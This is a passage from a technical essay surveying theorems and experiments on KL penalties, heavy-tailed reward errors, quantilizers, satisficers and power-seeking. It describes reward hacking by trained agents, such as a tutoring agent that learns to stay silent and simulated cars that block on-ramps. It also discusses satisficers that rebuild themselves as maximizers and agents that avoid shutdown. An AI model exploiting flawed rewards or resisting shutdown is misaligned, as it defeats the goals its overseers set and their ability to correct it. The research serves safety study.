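where U is the agent's score for a history, the sum runs over all histories h′, and T is a small positive number. As T approaches zero, the agent becomes an argmax planner. For a general T, the rule is the same as the regularized optimizer's, with a reference policy that gives every history equal probability. The skeptic agreed that this agent would need an adversarially robust score, but thought the design impractical.

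The skeptic proposed sampling from a learned distribution instead. If a program draws 10,000 images from a generator trained on photographs of faces and keeps the five that a face detector scores highest, the results should still be faces. A search over all possible images would more likely find meaningless patterns that fool the detector. The defender agreed with both predictions but pointed out that the protection depends on how many samples the program draws. It may fail if someone repeats the selection many times or uses a generator that produces deceptive images more often.

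If one in a million of the plans an agent considers is an exploit, an agent that compares 10,000 plans has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. If it does this a thousand times during a long task, it will see about ten. The skeptic's agent is safer than an argmax planner because its habits make exploits rare among the plans it considers. But this advantage shrinks as the agent compares more plans or works for longer, unless it also learns to recognize and reject exploits.

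### An observation that would separate the two sides

A useful test needs an agent with a known error in its own evaluations. Researchers could train one to collect diamonds without ever showing it a Liemond, then check that it rates Liemonds as highly as diamonds. They would then measure how often it proposes making Liemonds when it writes a single plan, and how often it chooses them as it compares more and more plans.

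Suppose one plan in 100,000 involves Liemonds, and these plans always score highest. An agent that drew plans at random and kept the best would choose Liemonds 0.1 percent of the time when comparing 100 plans, and about 9.5 percent of the time when comparing 10,000. If the real agent chose them in 30 percent of trials with only 100 plans, its planning would be steering it toward the error, as the defender predicts. If it almost never chose them even with 10,000 plans, its habits or judgment would be keeping it away, as the skeptic predicts. A rate near 9.5 percent with 10,000 plans would mean that the agent neither seeks nor avoids the error. The skeptic would then be right about its motives, but the defender would be right that it needs a robust evaluator, because comparing enough plans would select the error anyway.

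## Theorems on what a KL penalty does and does not prevent

The skeptic's agent was safe because its habits made exploits rare among the plans it considered. A language model gets such habits from its reference policy, and fine-tuning can weaken them. Developers use the KL penalty to limit this weakening. Several theorems show that how well the penalty works depends on how the reward's errors are distributed and where the reference policy came from.

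### The best policy under a penalty

Write π₀ for the reference policy, π for the new policy and r(x) for the reward of an output x. Training maximizes the average reward under π minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀). To find the best possible π, define

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. Putting this expression in place of r(x) turns the training objective into

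β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The quantity β ln Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. This proves the rule used in the 1,000-plan example, that each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that this makes the new odds between any two outputs equal to their old odds times exp(reward difference/β). If both were equally likely at the start, their new odds depend only on their proxy rewards and β. With β at 0.1, an image whose proxy reward is 0.2 too high becomes about seven times as likely as an equally good one whose reward is correct.

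Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π\* is the updated belief. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, the best policy is the original model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. For example, if the original model has only two possible replies, both equally likely, and the scorer gives them a 90 percent and a 30 percent chance of being inoffensive, the best policy gives the first reply 75 percent of the time.

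Lowering β to 0.1 has the same effect as seeing ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength. The better reply then gets more than 99.99 percent of the probability. If the scorer has made a mistake, the formula counts that mistake ten times.

Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output or outputs. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because a language model should be able to produce more than one text. They also distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the chosen one. The formula describes only the target, so it does not explain, for example, why average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training in an earlier experiment.

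### An action with a one-in-a-million chance

Suppose one action has a starting probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while every other action has a reward of 0. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the action's weight by exp(10), or about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 2 percent. Halving β to 0.05 raises the multiplier to exp(20), or about 485 million, and the probability to about 99.8 percent. The probability is 50 percent when β is about 0.072.

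If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty guarantees that no output becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start. An output that starts with a probability of one in a billion stays below about 0.002 percent. An output that starts at zero stays there, but language models give every string of text at least a tiny probability.

Making the one-in-a-million action certain adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, of KL divergence. If the model writes 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) while carrying out the action, the average is only 0.0014 nats per token, so the total divergence over a whole task is more informative than the average.

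The total can also grow without anyone lowering β, because some training methods periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that k such rounds should lead to the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. With β at 0.1, the first round would raise the rare action's probability to 2 percent and the second to 99.8 percent.

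In the paper's experiments, the proxy reward with resets ended up roughly where this predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher than in a single round with a weaker penalty. The optimum alone cannot account for that difference, and the paper's proposed explanation is the path that training takes. Two runs with the same target and similar proxy scores can differ in how much they exploit the proxy.

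### Rewards with heavy tails

The guarantee for the one-in-a-billion action relied on the reward having a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when there is no maximum. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The answer depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how the probability of a value above x shrinks as x grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal curve, this probability shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, it shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, which means that e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t.

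Their first theorem shows that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Since each of those rewards exceeds t, together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)), where X is the reward under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises.

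For example, suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³. A reward above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 adds more than 100 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats. If the probability were e^(−x) instead, raising the average to 100 would require a KL divergence of at least 94 nats. The formula for the penalized optimum also fails for the heavy 1/x³ tail, because Z is infinite for every β. No policy is optimal, since another always scores higher.

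A second proof extends the result to language models, where each token adds to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true utility is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the true utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization fails to improve true utility. But the theorem sets no lower limit on true utility, so the new policy's rare, extreme outputs could be harmless gibberish or something much worse.

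Kwa and colleagues also prove that stronger optimization can keep helping even when the proxy contains errors. Suppose the proxy is the sum of true utility and an independent error, both are light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit. As β falls toward zero and optimization grows stronger, the best policy's true utility then rises without limit. The same division between heavy and light tails appears, under slightly stricter conditions, when a system accepts only outputs that score above a threshold.

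Independence is a demanding condition because it requires the size and direction of the scorer's errors to be unrelated to how good an output is. Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample that it is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In their example, quality follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored without error. A score of 10 then requires either quality ten standard deviations above average or an error about five times its standard deviation. The error is far more likely, so a search for very high scores returns outputs of middling quality.

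To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier.

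They also searched for inputs that Starling would score especially highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it just 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising average reward by only about 0.02. The reward models they tested therefore seemed to be light-tailed.

This is moderately reassuring, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors without proving them, and the search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. The errors are also probably not independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think may explain why experimenters still observe overoptimization. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason that training on human feedback has worked.

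Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it can create a new error where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. If a trading program's reward has a floor and a ceiling, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, so the reward gives the program no incentive to distinguish between them.

Another remedy is to replace KL with a different penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example with the one-million threshold, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 23 nats instead of 0.003. The paper proves that a fixed budget under such a penalty bounds the growth of the proxy reward for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones. Limiting the inflation of the score is a weaker achievement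 than improving the true utility.

### When the reference policy only imitates trusted people

A penalty for leaving the reference policy is only as good as that policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to a model trained to predict human text without staying close to the people who wrote the text. Developers usually start from such a model and hope that staying close to it will also keep the system close to those people.

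KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a new policy can be close to a model that is close to trusted people and still be far from those people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, and a model trained on their behavior gives it a probability of one in 1,000 but otherwise matches them. The divergence of the people from the model is then only about 0.001 nats. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Training a predictor makes the divergence of the people from the model small, but a safety guarantee would need a limit on the divergence of the new policy from the people.

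Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that predicts the trusted people's actions much as AIXI predicts its observations, by weighing every possible program, favoring shorter ones and updating by Bayes' rule. Any program that has predicted the people well so far can be altered so that, once some event E occurs, it stops behaving like them and follows a policy with near-maximal reward. If E has never happened, the original and altered programs have made the same predictions, so past data can't favor either one, and the imitator can distinguish them only by length.

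Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If the clause took 20 bits, the imitator would have to give the altered programs about a millionth as much weight as the originals. A fine-tuned agent could then wait for E and switch to the high-reward policy with a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats from the imitator. A realistic clause would be much longer, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a search for good policies. But even with a 1,000-bit clause, the divergence would be at most about 693 nats, however long the agent kept acting afterwards.

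More training data helps little. As the imitator sees more, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complicated, which lengthens the clause. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Nobody can run this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. They used Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference policy for an agent that played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. A separate classifier judged how positive each reply was, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that judgment. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

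The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token but could not tune it. The penalty was either too weak to restrain the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy, or so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and because empty replies use few tokens, the agents could collect many rewards of 0.5 before the conversation ended. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because after that the transcript was a series of empty lines and Mixtral itself predicted more empty lines. The 10-nat agents used most of their KL budget on the same strategy, with moderate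 success. A language model acting as judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agents' in 89 percent of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agents' in 85 percent.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a behavior with a starting probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent moved more than 10 nats away from human behavior while staying within 10 nats of the model. Nobody measured how often teachers do this, so this is an estimate. When conversations were longer but had the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

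The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can, with only a small KL divergence, shift a predictive model into a simple behavior that the people it learned from would avoid. It does not confirm every step of the theorem. Silence is a simple strategy whatever the reward, so the result is weak evidence about whether near-optimal policies are generally simple enough for the argument to work. The experiment also included only a handful of training runs, and the harm it showed was only bad teaching.

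Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on total variation distance, another common measure of the difference between distributions, would be worse than one on KL, so they do not attribute the problem to KL in particular. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even if the reference policy is perfect.

One proposed alternative is to change the imitator. A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 10 percent, 1 percent and zero, the imitator gives it zero. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true model of the trusted people is in the set, the imitator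 never gives an action a higher probability than they do. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people.

Cohen and colleagues say that nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so they could not test it. An ensemble of several networks might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could miss the one model that matters. The agent would also need people to answer its questions, although an earlier theorem implies that it would ask less and less often. Any method that keeps a system close to human behavior may also limit how far it can surpass people.

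The ideal imitator is unsure what people would do in a new situation, which leaves room for exploitation, but real networks can also have the opposite fault of being too certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policies were networks trained on expert demonstrations. Away from the demonstrations, these networks made poor predictions with near certainty. The KL penalty grows with the inverse square of the reference policy's spread, so it became enormous in unfamiliar states and made training slow and unstable. Such a penalty does keep the agent close to the reference policy, but in those states the policy is a bad guess about what the expert would have done. Replacing the networks with a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data fixed the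 problem.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Even with a trustworthy reference policy, a penalty on actions may not account for their consequences. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated program that administers insulin to people with diabetes. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on that reward is only a little more likely than the reference policy to give slightly less insulin at each step, but these small changes add up, and the patient's glucose settles far outside the healthy range.

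Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a large family of penalties on actions, including KL, cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their construction, an agent starts in a good state and can move permanently to a bad one, which has a higher proxy reward. Suppose the task lasts about 100 steps, and the reference policy makes the move with a probability of 1 percent at each step, and the new policy with 2 percent. The KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats for each step in the good state, but the share of time in the bad state rises from a half to two-thirds. If the task is ten times as long and both probabilities are ten times smaller, that share rises by the same amount, while the divergence per step is about 0.0004 nats.

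The total KL is about 0.13 nats in both versions, so the change looks negligible only because the KL is averaged over steps. A limit on the total KL would also limit the shift in states, because the KL between two policies' complete runs is always at least as large as the KL between the states they reach.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing changes in the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the average of new probability/old probability under the new policy, minus 1. Making a one-in-a-million action certain gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats but a χ² of almost a million.

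This choice leads to a guarantee. Let c be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains in each reward's standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/c) × [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²)].

If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantee that the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound drops to −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. The guarantee holds only if the new policy avoids anything the reference policy never does. In some environments the bound cannot rise above zero, even though a better policy exists.

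Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of glucose control, pandemic policy and road traffic, in a small grid world, and on a chatbot. The results below are median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true objective.

| Policy | Glucose | Pandemic | Traffic | Chatbot |
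|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | 16.94 |
| Trained on true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 | not run |

Without a penalty, optimization did serious damage in every simulation. In the traffic simulation, for example, automated cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which raised the average speed by leaving other drivers stuck. The ordinary KL penalty prevented this damage in every simulation, but in the glucose and pandemic simulations it left the true reward about where it started. The penalty on states and actions allowed real gains, especially for glucose. These results all use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which would be harder to choose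 for a designer who cannot measure the true reward.

For a chatbot that writes a single reply, penalties on actions and penalties on states are equivalent. Each state consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far, so a policy can reach different states only by choosing different tokens. This does not hold for an agent that uses tools or has a long conversation, because its states also depend on how the software or the other person responds. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to diverge as developers train more systems like this.

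## Theorems on agents that settle for less than the maximum

A KL penalty restrains an agent, but the agent still looks for the best trade-off it can get. Designers could instead build a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. Another option is a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10 percent if q is 0.1).

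In the list of 1,000 plans, ten exploits score 20 and the other plans score between 0 and 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 finds about 109 acceptable plans, and if it chooses among them at random, it picks an exploit about 9 percent of the time. With a threshold of 15, only the exploits are acceptable. The definition also doesn't specify how a satisficer chooses among acceptable plans, and most of the arguments about satisficers depend on how it does.

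### The quantilizer's bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps the top-scoring actions that together have probability q, drops the rest, and divides by q so that the new probabilities add up to one. Therefore

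Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, and

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a) for every cost c(a) that is never negative.

The first line is an equality for actions entirely inside the top fraction. An action that straddles the boundary has a probability below the bound. Multiplying the first line by the cost and summing over actions gives the second. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has an expected cost at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows what the cost is.

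Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. The guarantee has to hold for every cost, including one that is 1 for a single action and 0 for everything else, so a strategy that keeps it can't make any action more than 1/q times likelier. A quantilizer scores highest under that limit because it raises the probability of the best action to its cap, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

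The exploits in the list of plans have a combined starting probability of 1 percent. A quantilizer picks an exploit 10 percent of the time when q is 0.1 and every time when q is 0.01. Both rates equal the bound because the exploits have the highest scores.

For rare actions, the bound is much stricter than a KL limit of the same size. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats, from its trusted distribution. It can raise an action's probability from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. A policy constrained only by that KL limit could raise it to about 38 percent.

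### From one decision to 10,000

A risk of one in 10,000 may be tolerable for a single decision. If an agent makes 10,000 independent decisions at that risk, the probability of at least one dangerous action is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 percent. Drawing actions directly from the trusted distribution would carry a risk of about 1 percent over the same number of decisions. The 63 percent figure is an upper bound, which the quantilizer reaches only if the dangerous action always ranks in the top 1 percent.

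Plans that need several unusual steps are a greater problem. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, each with a probability of 1 percent under the trusted distribution, so the whole plan has a probability of one in ten billion. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q at 0.01 may take all five with certainty. If it instead quantilizes once over complete plans, the probability is at most one in 100 million. Quantilizing over plans requires a trusted distribution over complete plans, which is harder to obtain than one over single actions. It also gives no protection in the earlier example, where the dangerous action already has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 decisions, and dividing by q brings the limit close to 100 percent.

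MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward, and gives an efficient algorithm. It describes its setting as essentially a generalization of repeated games in which the costs are independent. That kind of assumption would be less plausible with a patient adversary, or with a plan whose early steps make later harm possible.

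### What the trusted distribution has to supply

The bound is only relative to the quantilizer's trusted distribution. If that distribution gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 percent, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 may cause it every time. The distribution also has to be accurate. The earlier imitation model gives a 1-in-1,000 chance to something the trusted people never do, so the same quantilizer may do it 10 percent of the time.

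Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that the guarantee can fail even with real demonstrations from competent people. Taylor's proof assumes that whatever the score leaves out is a cost, but it could also be a benefit. For example, half of the demonstrated actions might have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000, averaging zero. A quantilizer with q at 0.5 might then sample only from the harmful half. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the possible loss has none either, and only plain imitation keeps its guarantee.

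Carey also tested quantilizers in three modified video games that gave the agents a flawed score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, although its true performance depended on how long it stayed up and how far it traveled. In all three games, reinforcement learning achieved a high score but poor true performance, and the quantilizers' true performance was better. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey trained the agents on a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games. The top 1 percent of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

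In a comment thread at the research organization Forethought, someone who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Best-of-n sampling approximates a quantilizer without any training. An output can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, so its probability can rise at most n-fold. Best-of-100 therefore has the same 100-fold cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and it depends in the same way on the model that supplies the draws.

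### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues that a satisficer capable of improving itself can easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so a maximizer with the same goal should yield at least as much expected utility. If the satisficer already has a complicated strategy that would meet its threshold, a maximizer could carry out that strategy or a better one, so rewriting itself may be the satisficer's simplest acceptable plan.

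A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he offers her 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because it meets her target, so her expected total is 8.5, which is too low. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will refuse the 9 and take the 10, which raises her expected total to 9.

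Other commenters found ways around this. An agent that commits to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the first offer without rewriting itself, though it would then act like a maximizer in this game. An agent that values 9 paperclips as much as 10 would have no reason to switch. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a utility function that stops rising at 9.

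The argument does not depend on self-modification. As another commenter noted, an agent that can't change its own code could build a separate maximizer, which might keep going after the target is met. A low target does not rule this out. But when a satisficer has many acceptable plans, Armstrong's inequality shows only that building a maximizer would be one of them, and whether the agent would choose it depends on how it breaks ties. A commenter argued that trying to take over the world would provoke opposition, so an agent with modest aims might do better with modest requests.

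A quantilizer has some protection here because, as MIRI points out, maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If the trusted people would hand a decision to a maximizer once in a million times, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. The protection is weaker where delegation is common. Engineers start optimization programs every day, so starting another would not be unusual in a distribution built from their behavior.

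*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. Unlike a satisficer, such an agent misses its goal if the expected value exceeds the target.

### Power-seeking without maximization

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that some tendencies usually attributed to maximization do not require it. In its simplest example, from Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if he goes left, but he can get either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Two of the three outcomes require him to survive.

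There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The table groups them by the utility of death and shows how often three kinds of agent survive. The minimizer seeks the lowest utility, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

| Utility of death | Number of assignments | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | never | always | half the time |
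| 5 | 2 | always | always | half the time |
| 0 | 2 | always | never | always |

The maximizer survives under four of the six assignments, and so does the minimizer, which always makes the worst possible decision. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die under two assignments and equally likely to survive or die under the other four.

For the maximizer, swapping utilities explains the count. If an assignment makes death best, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best. Each assignment that favors death therefore produces two that favor survival, and different death-favoring assignments never produce the same survival-favoring one.

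The general theorem concerns any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and returns the probabilities of two sets of outcomes, A and B. Turner and Tadepalli call the procedure retargetable if n different relabelings turn each setting that favors A into one that favors B, and the resulting settings are all distinct. Among the relabeled versions of any setting, at least n times as many then favor B as favor A. For example, if 500 outcomes require survival and one requires death, at least 500 times as many utility assignments lead a maximizer to survive as to die. A procedure that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the setting never changes its choice.

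"Power" here means the ability to reach many outcomes. Survival counts as power-seeking because a dead player has no options left. The result covers satisficers, best-of-n with uniform random draws, and any other procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. It covers quantilizers only when the base distribution is uniform.

That condition matters a great deal, because a trusted distribution can break the tendency that the theorem describes, although enough optimization pressure restores it. Suppose the ghost stands for shutdown, and trusted people would choose shutdown 98 percent of the time and each fruit 1 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q at 0.5 then avoids shutdown at most 4 percent of the time under any of the six assignments. If q is 0.01, the best fruit alone can fill the top fraction, and the agent always avoids shutdown under four of the six.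 The KL-penalized optimum behaves similarly. With β at 5, it is more likely to choose shutdown than to avoid it under every assignment, while with β at 1 it is more likely to avoid shutdown under four.

A system must also be capable enough for changes to its reward to affect where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, cannot learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult exploration game, so no choice of reward can steer it elsewhere. An algorithm that can reach the next three rooms could learn to collect either a key in the first room or a sword farther on. If a reward that favors the key keeps it in the first room, swapping the rewards for the two items makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because developers value methods that can teach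 many tasks. On this view, today's weak agents are safe because they cannot carry out dangerous plans, and a modest standard of success would add little protection once they could.

### What the counting does not establish

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems show much about catastrophe. His paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) mainly criticizes the 2021 theorem that Turner and Tadepalli generalized, which concerned only optimal agents. He argues that keeping one's options open falls far short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money, he says, would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

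He also objects to counting possible goals as if nobody had chosen among them. An agent could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these four acts make helping her the wrong choice, but that doesn't mean we should expect a fairly decent agent to harm her. Designers choose rewards deliberately, and the theorem does not show that they will choose badly.

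In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. The theorem's defenders could answer that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown. But then the number of states is a poor guide to behavior, which also undermines the original argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown. Or they could accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

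The best reply starts from the limits that Turner and Tadepalli place on their own results. They say that the results do not prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI, and they exclude systems that share human interests or that nobody can retarget. On this reading, the theorem removes one reason to expect designers to succeed, namely that real agents fall short of the maximum, but it does not estimate how often designers will fail. Safety then has to come from the choice of goal, a trusted distribution, or limits on what the agent can do. This answers the critics who rely on imperfect optimization alone, but it does not answer Thorstad's main point, because a share of relabeled goals is not a probability. The mistakes in a real proxy reward are not random shuffles of the intended values, and many would still give the worst outcomes low scores.

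A defender can also argue that a company that trains an agent to run a factory rewards it for goods produced. Neither shutdown nor counting sheep in Dreamland produces any, so the agent would have a reason to avoid both, however many states Dreamland contained. That is a plausible claim about what companies reward, but the argument no longer relies on counting states, and the defender still has to explain why the agent would go as far as disempowering people to keep the factory running.

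## Measurements of how far fine-tuning moves a model

In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation, an insulin program changed its actions only slightly at each step and still harmed its patients. Similarly, small changes to a model's weights can produce large changes in its outputs. Pope, who expects training to stay local, has argued that Russell's claim about neglected variables going to extremes is largely false for deep learning, because most of a network's weights do not grow to extreme values. Some weights do reach the hundreds in certain designs. But under a method of setting initial weights that theorists often study, the average change in a weight during training approaches zero as networks get wider.

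Pope himself called this example mostly irrelevant, and it is weak evidence because small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose an output depends on a million weights, each with a gradient of 0.001, so that a small increase in a weight raises the output by a thousandth as much. If training moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output, each move adds one millionth, and the output rises by 1 in total. If the output is the log-odds of one reply over another, that raises an even chance of the first reply to 73 percent. With a trillion weights, the gradients and the moves could each be as small as 0.000001 and the output would still rise by 1.

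The direction of the moves matters as much as their size. If random noise had moved each of the million weights by 0.001, the contributions would mostly have canceled, and the output would typically have changed by only about 0.001. In addition, Russell's variables were features of the world rather than network weights, and a network with modest weights can still recommend something extreme.

### Sparse updates

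*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after fine-tuning, covering ten language models and seven training algorithms. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86 percent were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

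Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The restricted runs ended with almost the same weights as the originals and scored at least as well on every test. KL penalties had little effect on how many weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is that reinforcement learning usually trains a model on text close to what it already writes.

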